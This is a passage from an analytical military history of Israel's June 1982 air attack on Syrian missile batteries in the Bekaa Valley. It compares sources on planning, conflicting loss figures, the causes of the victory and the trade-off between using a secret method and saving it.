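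Such rehearsals make a method reliable only if the model is accurate. The copy near Haifa was of an SA-3, while the SA-6 had been the greater danger in 1973. A crew could practise perfectly against a dummy SA-6 and still meet a radar mode that nobody had recorded. The flights near real batteries reduced this risk, but no rehearsal could show how the Syrians would react to the full attack.

Clary also reports that Israel held a series of exercises on its northern border, and that the Syrians and the PLO reacted to the first five but not to later ones. The ninth was the invasion. The exercises may have helped the ground forces on 6 June, but they can hardly have hidden an air attack three days later, when Israeli and Syrian troops were already fighting.

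### Margins and fallbacks

Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that the air force doubled the power and the amount of its jamming. It also dropped twice as much chaff as its operations research staff had calculated it needed. He connects this with the "trauma" of 1973 and the wish to pass the test with the highest possible score. Doubling protects against a moderate error in the calculation, but much less against a wrong assumption. Chaff has to be cut to suit a radar's wavelength, so twice as many strips of the wrong length would still do little. To get the length right, the air force depended on its recordings of Syrian signals.

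Ivry also required two confirmations before he counted a battery as destroyed, since smoke or a bad viewing angle could mislead an observer. If one report in ten is wrong, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 19 batteries reported destroyed still works. With two independent reports for each battery, the chance falls to 17 per cent. The second report adds little, however, if both observers are looking at the same smoke. Ivry nevertheless stopped the attack when six batteries had only one confirmation, because he thought the danger of Israeli aircraft shooting one another down had become too great.

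The planners applied the same caution to the bombs. According to The Jerusalem Post, each aircraft in one Phantom squadron carried two guided bombs, at a million dollars each, and the plan was to drop four on each battery. About half of the squadron trained for this attack, and the other half was to bomb the sites by traditional methods if the guided bombs failed. One of the cell's commanders told Finkel this was because the Syrians might jam the anti-radiation missiles, or the Soviet Union might have found a way to counter television guidance. In either case, four guided bombs per battery would have been no help, but a pilot with ordinary bombs could still have attacked. Peled used to joke about the "thirteen backups to backups" that his staff had collected. An officer who took over the operations department in 1977 recalled that Peled approved money for a fourteenth on the officer's first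 day.

### The 24-hour postponement

On 7 June, Ivry did not know exactly how Syria would rearrange its air defences. He asked for a day's delay to see where the Syrians would concentrate their defence and to avoid a surprise in the middle of the attack. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, he also had almost 100 aircraft, mostly Phantoms, armed for Tuesday, 8 June, in case the fighting forced him to attack early.

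The five SA-6 batteries that then arrived from the Golan Heights showed why he had wanted to wait. If the Israelis had not known where they were, these batteries could have fired at aircraft attacking the others. Finkel reports that Ivry insisted on attacking the whole array because he considered a partial attack more dangerous. Finkel dates the transfer to the night of 8 June, while Ivry puts it a night earlier. Ivry's date fits better, since Israel's commanders were already using the move as an argument on the evening of the 8th.

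Ivry took the weakening of the defences in front of Damascus as a sign that Syria did not expect a general war. A hypothetical example shows how strong such evidence could be. Suppose he had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Syria meant to fight a general war. Suppose also that there was a 10 per cent chance Syria would move the batteries if it did, and a 50 per cent chance if it meant to confine the fighting to Lebanon. The move should then have reduced his estimate to about 8 per cent.

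The inference had weak points. Ivry does not say how many batteries stayed on the Golan, and if there were many, the move exposed Damascus very little. An SA-6 battery could also drive back as quickly as it had come. Most importantly, the move was evidence of what Syria planned before it lost its missiles, and the loss might have changed that plan. The commanders treated the risk as small but real, so they asked the cabinet to decide.

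Ivry recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that even after the cabinet had agreed, the mood in the command post was like that before a school-leaving exam. The staff had practised for years but still worried about "unexpected questions".

The attack was originally planned to start at noon. In his chapter, Ivry attributes the change to 14:00 to the length of the cabinet meeting, but he told Finkel that he chose the hour to get the most from the chaff, which aircraft had begun to drop at 12:00. The Jerusalem Post reports that the start slipped first to 13:00 and then to 14:00, so the cabinet may have caused the first delay and the chaff the second. Two hours of falling chaff might have warned the Syrians that an attack was coming, a risk that neither Ivry nor Finkel discusses.

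## The attack of 9 June 1982 and what it destroyed

Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that the cabinet approved the attack after 11:00, about an hour later than the time he gave in his magazine interview. He then telephoned the commanders of his bases and control units to check that each knew of the decision and was ready. Weapons and Warfare reports that Eitan called him from the prime minister's office at 13:30 and said, "Time to act. Good luck!" The Jerusalem Post reports that the fighters began taking off at 13:45, in radio silence, and that one Phantom squadron flew out over the sea until its crews could see the Lebanese coast.

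### The strikes on the batteries

As the attack opened at 14:00, Syria recalled its fighters to give the missile crews a free field of fire, and the crews began to engage the decoys. Israel then jammed the crews' radars from several places at once. Clary lists the Boeing 707, ground stations, CH-53 helicopters and the attacking aircraft, and says that rockets scattered more chaff. Israeli artillery shelled the sites, correcting its aim with television pictures from a drone, and Ze'ev missiles spread bomblets over them. This fire harassed the crews just as they had to interpret a degraded radar picture.

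The Phantoms fired their anti-radiation missiles next. According to Weapons and Warfare, the first wave had 24 Phantoms, each with two missiles called "Purple Fists", which they launched from nearly 22 miles away. That makes 48 missiles, or two to three for each battery. An SA-2 had an effective range of about 19 miles and an SA-6 a shorter one, so the Phantoms could fire from outside the batteries' range. Weapons and Warfare wrongly says the missiles detected heat. Clary identifies them as the Shrike and the Standard, and "Purple Fist" was probably the Israeli name for the Standard.

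An anti-radiation missile may wreck a radar and leave the launchers intact. One-ton television-guided glide bombs could destroy much more of a battery. Avi Barber, who commanded a Phantom squadron, described his own attack to The Jerusalem Post. He identified an SA-6 battery from 32 kilometres, flew a little closer and released a bomb. It flew on autopilot at first, and then his navigator steered it to the target. The control centre radioed "Alfa", which meant a hit. The plan was to use four bombs on each battery. Carrying it out in full against 19 batteries would have taken 76 bombs and cost $76 million.

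Ivry did not use laser-guided bombs in this first attack. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they were "too slow", presumably because someone has to keep a laser on the target until the bomb lands. They were useful later, when a battery could no longer shoot back.

In the last phase of the attack as Clary describes it, F-16s, Skyhawks and Kfirs came in low and attacked the surviving radar vans and launchers from several directions at once, using cluster bombs, ordinary bombs and stand-off weapons. Some Syrian crews kept firing missiles without guidance after losing their radars. Others lit smoke to hide their sites from laser-guided weapons, but they lit it too late, and the smoke showed the pilots where the sites were.

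Estimates of how long the attack took range from ten minutes to two hours, probably because they cover different parts of it. Clary's ten minutes may cover only the main blow, while Weapons and Warfare gives 45 minutes for three waves. The Jerusalem Post's 110 minutes end shortly before Ivry stopped the attack at about 16:00.

### The air battle

About 20 minutes after the attack began, Syria sent its fighters back up to protect the missiles from Israeli aircraft. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that the fighters came in formations three to five minutes apart, always along the same route, so he could set ambushes for them with his own aircraft.

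Syrian pilots relied on ground-controlled interception, in which a controller watches both sides on a large radar and tells the pilot by radio where to fly and look. The radar in a fighter's nose covers only a limited area ahead, so without the controller a pilot may not know that an enemy is beside or behind him. Israel jammed the radio link. Clary quotes a witness on the ground who watched Syrian fighters fly figures of eight, apparently with no idea what to do next. An Israeli officer said the pilots seemed to be waiting to be shot down.

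Jamming was only part of the reason Syrian controllers could give their pilots little guidance. The Syrian command sent its fighters in fairly low to look for the attacking aircraft, and radars in Syria could not track them well at that height. Israel had already destroyed the radars in Lebanon. Even with clear radio, controllers could have told the pilots little about what was around them, so the strikes on the ground radars weakened Syria's fighters as well as its missile batteries.

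The Israelis could see much more of the battle. According to Clary, drones over Syrian airfields transmitted video of the MiGs taking off. Syria's own statements give this some support. *Friday, June 11, 1982*, part of the Institute for Palestine Studies' daily chronology of the war, records a Syrian report of two Israeli drones shot down over Damascus. Radar aircraft and F-15s then directed the interceptions. Clary writes that the Syrians' warning receivers detected a radar-guided attack only from the front or the rear, so the Israelis approached from the side. Israeli missiles could hit a fighter from any direction, whereas a Syrian pilot had to get behind his target. Syria jammed radios too, but the Israelis had sets that kept changing frequency.

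Ivry was more worried about his own side. Israel at times had more than 100 aircraft over about 1,500 square miles, and he had to stop his controllers from engaging contacts they had not identified. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he let in only one formation of four fighters at a time, for fights of one or two minutes, and accepted that some MiGs would escape. He drew some of the fights over Israeli troops so that they could capture Syrian airmen to exchange for any Israelis taken prisoner, and they captured nine.

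By his count, Israel shot down 26 Syrian aircraft in 40 minutes and lost none. It is hard to say how much of this came from the jamming, because Israeli pilots had been beating Syrian pilots for years while the Syrians could still talk to their controllers. The jamming and the loss of the radars greatly increased this advantage and made the Syrians less likely to learn from each loss in time to change the route.

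### Why Ivry stopped

Towards 16:00 Aviem Sela, who was running the attack on the batteries, told Ivry that it was time to stop. The two men remember the conversation differently. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that Sela reported 13 batteries destroyed, with two confirmations each, and the other six paralysed, with one confirmation each. In Sela's account in *Weapons and Warfare*, he had 14 destroyed and proposed to "destroy the rest tomorrow". Ivry therefore thought the job was finished, while Sela expected to resume the attack the next day.

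Their reasons also differed. Ivry was concerned about friendly fire. Sela thought the result could not get any better, that Syria would bring in more batteries overnight anyway, and that only an hour of light remained. Sela must have misremembered the last point, because in June the sun sets over Lebanon more than two hours after 16:00.

Ivry agreed at once, without consulting Eitan, who was sitting beside him. He sent the remaining aircraft to support the army elsewhere in Lebanon, though some crews who had been waiting for a target had to drop their bombs in the sea before landing, which frustrated them. Sharon criticised the decision harshly, but it did little harm, since Israel attacked again the next day and lost no aircraft to the remaining batteries.

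### The two days that followed

During the night Syria moved more batteries into the valley. JTA's *Israel Hits Syrian Missiles Again* reported a second raid on 10 June, which an Israeli spokesman described as an attack on replacements. Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, June 10, 1982* reports four new batteries, of which Israel destroyed two and damaged two. Israel claimed to have shot down 20 Syrian fighters that day and another 18 on 11 June, before a ceasefire with Syria took effect at noon, 46 hours after the attack began.

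### Counting the batteries

Most of the conflicting figures for the batteries start from the same 19 sites:

| Batteries destroyed | Source | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 13, with 6 more paralysed | Ivry, in *Airpower in 20th Century* | 9 June, when the attack stopped |
| 14 | Sela, in Weapons and Warfare | 9 June, when the attack stopped |
| 15 of 19 | The Jerusalem Post | First 110 minutes |
| 17 of 19 | Clary | 9 June |
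| All 19 | Air & Space Forces Magazine | Within two hours |
| 29 of 30 | Popular accounts online | 9 June |

The first and fifth rows can describe the same facts. Ivry's 13 and 6 add up to 19, which is the number destroyed if paralysed batteries are counted as destroyed. The definition matters because an SA-6 battery that had lost only its radar could return to action with a replacement vehicle.

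The figures in between may reflect later checks of the six doubtful sites. The Jerusalem Post says Israel destroyed two more batteries on 10 June and the last ones on the final day. That would make 17 by the end of the second day, so Clary's figure may be the total for 10 June, not for the opening attack. The best estimate for the afternoon of 9 June is that Israel wrecked 13 to 15 batteries and silenced the others. The claim "all 19 within two hours" is too strong, because Sela and The Jerusalem Post both say Israel left some of the original batteries for later.

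The figure of 29 out of 30 cannot describe 9 June if the Israeli plan covered 19 batteries. It may be a total for the whole summer. Israel hit four more batteries on 10 June, and Ivry believed it hit another three in a later search, which brings the total to 26. Clary's bibliography also lists a 1986 magazine article titled "IAF vs SAM: 28:0", so a similar total had appeared by then. Alternatively, the figure of 29 may include batteries on the Syrian side of the border. Ivry describes the defences as lying both in the valley and along Lebanon's eastern border.

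### Counting the aircraft

The evening's first figures were lower than Ivry's. Sharon told a press conference that Israel had shot down at least 20 Syrian jets, as JTA reported, and Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, June 9, 1982* gives a range of 16 to 22. Such early counts often miss a few. The later ones grow mainly because they cover more days:

| Syrian aircraft lost | Source | Period |
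|---|---|---|
| 23 | Clary | 9 June |
| 26 | Ivry, in *Airpower in 20th Century* | 40 minutes on 9 June |
| 56 fighters and 3 helicopters | Israeli spokesman, in JTA | 6 to 10 June |
| 79 | Institute for Palestine Studies | 6 to 11 June |
| 82 | Air & Space Forces Magazine | Until the ceasefire on 11 June |
| 85 | Clary | Whole campaign |
| 97 | The Jerusalem Post | Three days |

The numbers fit together fairly well. JTA had reported at least seven Syrian jets lost before the attack. Adding Ivry's 26 and the 20 claimed on 10 June gives 53, close to the spokesman's 56. The highest total, 97, may include aircraft shot down from the ground. An overview of Israel's air wars in *Airpower in 20th Century* gives about 90 aircraft lost in three days of air combat and nine more shot down by anti-aircraft units. The Jerusalem Post says Israel shot down 90 aircraft within the first two hours, over three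 times Ivry's figure. The article probably counts three days of losses as one afternoon's.

Nearly all of these counts go back to Israeli claims, and air forces tend to claim too many victories. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets resupplying mauled Syrian forces* reports that Western defence experts estimated Syria had lost about a quarter of its Soviet-made aircraft. This is some outside evidence that the losses were very heavy, but it does not settle whether the total was 79 or 97.

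JTA reported that on the evening of 9 June Syria acknowledged the air battle but claimed to have shot down 35 Israeli aircraft. The Institute for Palestine Studies records a different Syrian claim of 19 for the same day. Thirty-five would have been more than a third of the 90 or so jets in the attack, and losses on that scale would have left wrecks and captured pilots. Syria was eager to display what it captured, and two days later it paraded an Israeli tank and its crew through Damascus, but no comparable group of pilots appeared. The claim of 35 was almost certainly propaganda, perhaps built on mistaken reports from crews who had seen their missiles hit decoys.

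Israel's claim of "no losses", which a spokesman announced on 10 June, referred to air combat. The JTA report of the announcement also mentions an Israeli pilot held prisoner and the bodies of five men from downed helicopters. Weapons and Warfare counts two Israeli aircraft lost to ground fire during the campaign. It also says that Syrian missiles hit one aircraft during the attack on the batteries, but then quotes Ivry as saying that none was damaged. Only the Syrian claims include an Israeli aircraft shot down in the attack itself.

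### Whether the attack was decisive

An attack on air defences is decisive in a narrow, tactical sense if the batteries stop working and the attacker's aircraft can then operate freely over the area.

The batteries did stop working on 9 June. The aircraft that flew to the sites after the first missiles had struck are better evidence of this than the radar silence. Weapons and Warfare puts 40 aircraft in this second wave, and none was lost. That alone could have been luck, since at the 4 per cent loss rate of the first days of 1973, 40 sorties would still have had about a one in five chance of ending without a loss. But the Israelis kept flying. Clary credits their fighters with more than 1,200 combat sorties, in which they would have lost 48 aircraft at the 1973 rate. Many of these sorties were probably patrols that no missile threatened, but the gap between 48 losses and the actual two is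 much too large for that to explain it all.

Israeli aircraft also gained the freedom to attack Syrian troops. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the air force attacked "a lot of tanks" with anti-tank missiles fired from helicopters and laser-guided bombs dropped from aircraft, and that it flew a night operation to stop an armoured division coming from the north. Weapons and Warfare says that the air force spared Syrian ground troops on the cabinet's orders, but Ivry is the better witness because he commanded these attacks. According to the CIA's 1984 memorandum, the Syrian military believed that its ground forces would have done better if the air force and air defences had not failed. This belief allowed the army to blame someone else, but it is consistent with what Israeli pilots were able to do.

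By both tests the attack was decisive from the afternoon of 9 June until the ceasefire. Israeli aircraft could fly freely but still met opposition, because Syrian fighters kept challenging them and Syria kept sending in batteries. Their freedom was also limited in the east, where batteries inside Syria could still fire across the border. Ivry said that one of those batteries' missiles later brought down a Phantom over Lebanon.

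## Why Israel won

Most of the people who explained the victory had reputations or secrets to protect. Syrian officers blamed their Soviet weapons, a Soviet military newspaper reported the defeat as a success, and Israeli commanders praised their crews while hiding their methods. They and later analysts offered four main causes: a method that Syria could not counter, the integration of Israel's sensors, command and weapons, Syria's poor training and exposed sites, and conditions that happened to suit Israel.

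All four factors were present on 9 June, so we cannot tell from that battle alone how much each one mattered. It helps to work out what should have happened without one of them, then look for an occasion when it was missing. Three occasions come fairly close: the war of October 1973, Israel's hunt for the batteries that Syria brought into Lebanon later in the summer of 1982, and an American air strike on the Syrians in Lebanon in 1983.

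### A method Syria could not answer

The combination of decoys, jamming and anti-radiation missiles left a Syrian crew with no good option, whether its radar transmitted or stayed silent. The crew could drive away, but a battery cannot fire while on the road, and nobody could give its radar new frequencies in an afternoon. If this combination was the main reason Israel won, well-trained crews would have lost too, and only a countermeasure prepared in advance could have saved them.

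Syria could have partly countered Israel's method in several ways, but it did not. Matthew Hurley, who reviewed the lessons of the battle in *Airpower Journal* in 1989, cites a 1981 article in *Soviet Military Review* that recommended alternative firing positions, ambushes, regular moves and dummy sites. None of these would have stopped the jamming, but dummy sites might have used up some of Israel's million-dollar bombs, and regular moves would have made the Israelis depend on information a few hours old. Israel's tools were not new either. Clarke and his colleagues thought its innovation was to use existing equipment in new ways.

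Stand-off precision weapons are a more convincing explanation for Israel's victory than the method as a whole. A battery can't hit a pilot who fires from beyond its range, however good its crew is. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that these weapons gave the Israelis the first shot, and that the missiles flew fast enough to improve the Phantoms' chances of getting away. Without them, the first Phantoms would have had to fly within range of working batteries, and Israel would probably have lost some. The later waves flew over the sites with ordinary bombs, so stand-off weapons mattered most in the opening minutes, while the Syrians could still aim.

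Clarke and his colleagues also thought Israel could probably have won control of the air over the Bekaa with a much less sophisticated and cheaper force. They doubted that such a force could have shot down 81 fighters so quickly without losing any of its own. They thought the air force could have attacked ground targets without precision weapons, but might not have picked out and destroyed the guidance radars so effectively. These are the opinions of ten officers, and nobody could test them. If the officers are right, Israel's advanced technology made the victory faster and more one-sided but was probably not necessary for it.

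One episode from the air battle gives their view some support. Israeli fighters began with the AIM-9L, a new and expensive heat-seeking missile that pilots could fire at an enemy from any direction. After the first engagements, according to Clarke, analysts found that pilots were taking many of their shots from behind, as they would have with an older missile. The air force then gave its senior pilots older, cheaper versions, and Israel still lost no fighter in air combat. Those pilots kept their other advantages, including better radars and a radar-guided missile, so the episode shows only that they could do without the AIM-9L.

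### Sensors, command and weapons working together

Stephens (2018), in *On Target*, presents the Bekaa as the prototype of "network-centric" warfare, in which commanders follow events as they happen and information goes straight to the fighter who needs it. The system was less automated than this suggests. Ivry passed information to his pilots by voice, and they looked up each battery's position in a printed booklet. Even so, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that with practice Ivry could pass a drone's sighting to a pilot within seconds.

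If integration was the main cause, an air force with good aircraft and poor coordination should have done badly against the same enemy. The first American air strike on the Syrians in Lebanon, in 1983, is close to such a case. Trench Art, an American military history site, contrasts that strike, which ended in disaster, with Israel's apparent freedom to bomb its opponents there. According to We Are The Mighty's *This botched air strike on Lebanon changed naval aviation forever*, the US Navy's strike warfare school afterwards developed more thorough planning, simpler coordination up and down the chain of command, attacks from less predictable directions and better use of jammers. Most of these are changes in organisation and tactics, which suggests that the navy did not think its aircraft had been the main problem.

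The comparison is imperfect because Syria had received new equipment and Soviet help since the previous summer. The Americans may therefore have faced stronger defences as well as having a worse plan.

Syria's lack of integration made the difference larger. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that Syria's missile defences followed Soviet doctrine and had a separate command. Hurley notes that Israel's air force had controlled the country's ground-based air defences since 1971. This difference in command may help explain why the Syrians cleared their fighters from the sky before letting the missile crews fire freely, while Ivry could keep fighters, bombers and drones in the air together.

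The Israelis had prepared margins and fallbacks, so their plan could survive the failure of some of its parts. Clarke and his colleagues go too far when they write that it required 100 per cent effectiveness from each of the five components they list: drones, jamming, artillery, stand-off missiles and strike aircraft. If the plan had needed all five and each had a 90 per cent chance of working, it would have failed about four times in ten (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), a risk no careful planner would accept. A good part of Israel's integration consisted of detecting failures quickly and having another unit ready to take over.

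### Syrian training, tactics and sites

Hurley thought that Soviet equipment was good but that the Syrians handled it appallingly. He quotes Leonard Perroots, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who said that the Syrians had used mobile missiles as if they were fixed and had put their radars in the valley instead of on the hills "because they didn't want to dig latrines".

Placing the batteries in the valley let aircraft hide behind the ridges. If a ridge eight kilometres from a radar rises 1,000 metres above it, an aircraft beyond the ridge and 24 kilometres from the radar stays hidden until it climbs 3,000 metres above the radar. The Phantoms used this kind of cover. But latrines were probably not the only reason the Syrians chose the valley. According to the terrain annex of the CIA's 1984 memorandum, the eastern slopes of the Lebanon Mountains are so steep that vehicles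 can cross them on only three main roads. A battery on the ridge would have been hard to supply and easy to trap, and the Syrian troops it was supposed to protect were largely in the valley.

Hurley's evidence also complicates the common claim that rigid Soviet tactics lost the battle. The Syrians followed Soviet practice closely in the air, relying on ground controllers whom Israel could jam, but on the ground they ignored Soviet advice about moving and hiding their batteries. Poor training and leadership can explain both failures. Clarke and his colleagues describe Syrian pilots who could not navigate at low level, climbed to see where they were, and were shot down. A senior Israeli officer told an interviewer that the Syrians would have lost in the same way in the best fighter in the world if they had flown it as they flew their own. Israeli crews had years of combat experience, and Hurley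 reports that ground crews could sometimes refuel and rearm an aircraft in less than ten minutes.

The fullest official comparison of the two forces is the memorandum of May 1984, which the CIA prepared with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the intelligence branches of the army, navy and air force. The agencies judged that the key to Israel's advantage was the "operational effectiveness" of its forces, by which they meant leadership, training, motivation, command and control, individual initiative, and an ability to get more out of a weapon. They thought promotion in the Syrian forces depended more on religion, family connections and political reliability than on skill, and that most Syrian conscripts had too little education to operate complex weapons as well as Israelis did. They also found that Syria was still training its fighter pilots in the tactics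 that had failed in June 1982.

A year earlier, the CIA's talking points on the war had put more weight on equipment, attributing the result of the air battle mainly to superior weapons and well-trained, aggressive aircrews. The two documents differ partly because the earlier judgement was about fighters, and an F-15 had a larger advantage over a MiG-21 than most Israeli equipment had over its Syrian counterpart.

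According to the 1984 memorandum, the Syrians blamed their defeat on Soviet weapons and not on how they had used them. The CIA and the other agencies took this as a sign that Syria was not dealing with its real problems. If the Syrians were right, they should have done better with their Western weapons. According to the CIA's talking points, their French-built Gazelle helicopters fired roughly 100 HOT anti-tank missiles, a French and German design, and scored about ten hits. Israeli helicopters fired 137 American TOW missiles and scored 89 hits, which is 65 per cent, although the document gives it as 72. The two missiles and their targets differed, and the Syrian helicopters had to operate under Israeli fighters, which shot down five of them. Still, a gap this large is hard to blame on Soviet weapons. The Soviet SA-6 had also done well in 1973.

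The Soviet Union had the opposite interest, since it was still selling these weapons. Its military newspaper *Red Star* announced that Syria had shot down 67 Israeli aircraft. Alongside this claim, Hurley notes that the Soviet Union sent the first deputy commander of its air defence forces to find out what had gone wrong. The Soviet air force's monthly magazine gave specialist readers a more serious discussion in a 1983 article on the implications of the air battles, which Benjamin Lambeth examined in a 1984 study for RAND. *Lessons from the Bekaa Valley* (Das, 2022), an Indian assessment that draws on Hurley and Lambeth, names the article's writer as a Colonel Dubrov.

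Private reactions in Moscow may have been different again. In *Airpower in 20th Century*, Ivry recalls meeting a Czechoslovak general who was studying there in 1982 and remembered the shock in the Soviet defence establishment. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's version, the general said the Soviets had realised that Western technology was superior. Both versions rely on Ivry's memory of what one man told him roughly ten years after the battle, so they are weak evidence of what Soviet officers concluded and even weaker evidence that Western technology was superior.

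The 1973 war is the best test of how much Syrian weakness explains Israel's victory in 1982. The CIA gives no reason to think that Syrian crews were better trained in 1973, and Syria had the same main types of missile. Yet Israel lost aircraft at a rate it could not have sustained for long. Poor Syrian training was therefore not enough to produce the 1982 result. It probably made the victory larger and quicker, because crews that moved often and transmitted rarely would have given Israel fewer targets during the two-hour attack.

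### A small theatre, known positions and a chosen hour

Clary, drawing on Lambeth, reports that the Israelis warned against drawing general lessons from the operation. It was limited in its aims, its intensity and the number of countries involved. The batteries were mostly in fixed positions that Israel already knew, and Israel had more forces and the initiative throughout. Das also writes that the Israelis often gave this warning. The warning deserves some weight because they had good reason to present their success as repeatable, especially to an enemy they wanted to deter.

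The CIA described the numbers of fighters in the air war as fairly balanced. But Syria sent its formations in one after another, so Israel could outnumber each one as it arrived without having more fighters in total.

If Israel's success depended on knowing where the batteries were, those that had moved most recently should have survived better than the others. Five of the 19 had arrived from the Golan Heights only a day or two before the attack, while most of the rest had been in place for over a year. By the time Ivry stopped the attack, the Israelis had silenced all 19, so they could evidently silence a battery that had only just arrived. But they had fully confirmed the destruction of only 13. The other six might have included all five recent arrivals or none of them, and no participant's account identifies them.

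The later hunt suggests more clearly that knowing the batteries' positions made the attack of 9 June fast and complete. About two weeks after the main battle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Syria moved more batteries into Lebanon, and a missile fired from Syria brought down a Phantom loitering in the area. Ivry sent drones after the new batteries, which kept taking cover in villages. He had to wait for them to come out into less populated places before attacking, and he believed he destroyed three of the four. Israel still had its method, command cell and practised crews, but the work became slower and more dangerous once the Syrians moved and hid. Drones could partly make up for not knowing the batteries' positions.

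The effect of choosing when to attack is harder to test. Israel could wait until it was ready in 1982, but not in 1973. This could explain much of the improvement even without new weapons, but nobody knows how well the air force's original 48-hour plan for 1973 would have worked.

The limits on the war helped both sides. They allowed Israel to concentrate on one valley and kept Syria from bringing its whole air defence system into the fight. But they also protected the batteries inside Syria and the airfields to which Syrian fighters could return. In a general war, Israel could have attacked more targets but would also have faced more threats.

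### How much was luck

Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that losing no aircraft was "mainly luck". The magazine links the remark to the crowded airspace, where aircraft risked collisions and friendly fire as well as Syrian attack.

He may have been modest, but the arithmetic partly supports him. About 90 Israeli jets took part in the attack. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being lost, there was a 40 per cent chance that all of them would return. At 2 per cent the chance was 16 per cent, and at 3 per cent it was 6 per cent. Israel could therefore have lost no jets even if it faced a real risk of losing one or two. The calculation treats the risks as independent, but a single controller's mistake could have endangered a whole formation.

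Luck of this kind explains why the score shows no Israeli losses, but not why so many separate radars failed within two hours or why Syrian pilots lost fight after fight for three days. Ivry did not rely on luck, which is partly why he stopped the attack when he did.

### What one battle can show

The four occasions can be set side by side. The entries are rough, and two of them are unknown.

| | Method new to Syria | Well-coordinated attacker | Weak Syrian crews | Known sites and chosen hour | Result |
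|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | No | No | Yes | No | Heavy Israeli losses |
| 9 June 1982 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All 19 batteries silenced, no losses |
| Later batteries, 1982 | No | Yes | Yes, but more cautious | Partly | About three of four destroyed, one Phantom lost |
| American strike, 1983 | Unknown | No | Yes, with more Soviet help | Unknown | Failure |

Four causes that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and history provides examples of only four. The causes also tend to appear together, which makes their effects harder to separate. An air force that works on coordination for years also finds the enemy's batteries, and a country that knows where the batteries are can choose when to attack. Between 1973 and 1982, almost everything on the Israeli side changed at once.

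Weak Syrian crews were not enough for Israel to win, because Syria's crews were also weak in 1973, when Israel did badly. Israel also did not need a method that was new to Syria to destroy batteries, since it kept destroying them after the Syrians had seen the method. Good coordination is the best supported of the four factors, because it is the only one found in both Israeli successes and in neither failure. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, and the later success was small.

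Even with more cases, it might not be possible to divide the credit neatly. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success with neither a new method nor good coordination, 30 per cent with either one alone, and 90 per cent with both. Adding the method then raises the chance by 10 points for a badly coordinated force and by 60 for a well-coordinated one. Neither figure is the method's true contribution, because most of its value depends on the coordination.

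The parts of Israel's attack in the Bekaa probably depended on each other. A decoy was useful because someone recorded the radar it provoked, and the recording was useful because a Phantom was ready to fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Wars of Eighty-Two* draws a similar conclusion from the Bekaa and the Falklands. It argues that the side with better training and leadership is hard to beat, and almost impossible to beat if it also has advanced weapons. Writers who credit the training and those who credit the weapons may then be describing the same advantage.

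Outsiders also had the most information about the causes that Israel was willing to advertise, as with the cover story about the E-2C. This makes the accounts harder to weigh, because an explanation can look strong in the literature when its evidence was just easy to obtain.

Hurley drew lessons about electronic warfare and organisation, but thought the most important lesson was not to infer too many. The 1984 memorandum is equally cautious. It states, "Major lessons are not normally drawn from minor wars," and warns that terrain and other factors would make some Israeli tactics unsuitable for open war on the Golan Heights, though it predicts that Israel would keep its overall superiority there. Weapons and Warfare is more confident about the missiles, and treats the Bekaa as an indication of how well Israel could suppress Syria's defences in a battle over the Golan.

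The cautious view in the memorandum seems better founded. On the Golan, Israeli pilots might again have had to support the army from the first hour, and Syria would have had less reason to hold back the rest of its defences. But no battle ever settled the disagreement. Ivry pointed out in *Airpower in 20th Century* that Israel did not have to fight another major war between 1982 and 2010.

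## Whether to use a secret method now or save it

Ivry recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that he received many compliments and one criticism at a briefing for former air force commanders on the evening of 9 June. The criticism was that Israel had exposed its weapon systems in a limited operation, so the other side could now prepare countermeasures for a "real war". Ivry thought this was legitimate, and he had worried about the same thing before the invasion. Part of his answer was that no other major war followed.

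### What an attack gives away

The critic feared that Israel had used up a one-time method, meaning one whose use teaches the opponent how to defeat it. Using a method can reveal that the capability exists, how it works and how to counter it, and an opponent may learn one of these without the others.

By the end of the afternoon Syria knew that Israel could silence a whole group of batteries, but its officers had much less evidence of how. A crew whose screen fills with false echoes sees the effect of jamming, but not the equipment or recordings used to produce it. Even a correct explanation might not have given Syria a remedy. In an article that August, *The Sixth Arab-Israeli Conflict*, Cordesman (1982) wrote that the Israelis had long been able to defeat the circuits that changed the SA-6 radar's frequencies. If so, Syria needed new electronics from Moscow. But a defender can sometimes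 find a partial remedy without understanding the attack. Moving a battery every few hours makes it harder to hit, whether a drone, a radar aircraft or a spy found it.

Israel's September 2024 attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, came much closer to using a method that could work only once. Israel blew up pagers that the group's members were carrying in Lebanon and Syria. After the first explosions, the obvious countermeasure was to get rid of the pager.

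Ivry replied to his critic that the air force had done its best to conceal its means, but that nobody could conceal a successful attack. He also argued that an air force that decides to attack missile batteries should use the best it has, because the best result deters most. He attributed "some" of the peace after 1982 to this deterrence. The absence of a general war between Israel and Syria after the attack is weak evidence for his claim, because the two countries had also gone nearly nine years without one before 1982, while Syria still trusted its missiles.

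Governments face a similar choice in peacetime. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) describes a trade-off between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it will work in war. It argues that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary probably could not counter it. Israel partly met the first condition. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that the air force had built elements from which it could design attack systems for different places and conditions, and that the system used in Lebanon was one variant. The critic may therefore have overestimated how much Israel had given away.

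Secrecy also had a drawback before the war. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* says that one reason to reveal a secret capability in a crisis is to substitute for military action. Israel faced such a crisis in 1981, when Begin threatened to attack the missiles unless Syria removed them. But Syria's best evidence of how an attack would go came from 1973, when the missiles had done well, and Israel could not show that it could now defeat them without giving Syria time to prepare. A convincing demonstration might have persuaded Syria to remove the missiles without a fight, but it might also have ruined the attack a year later.

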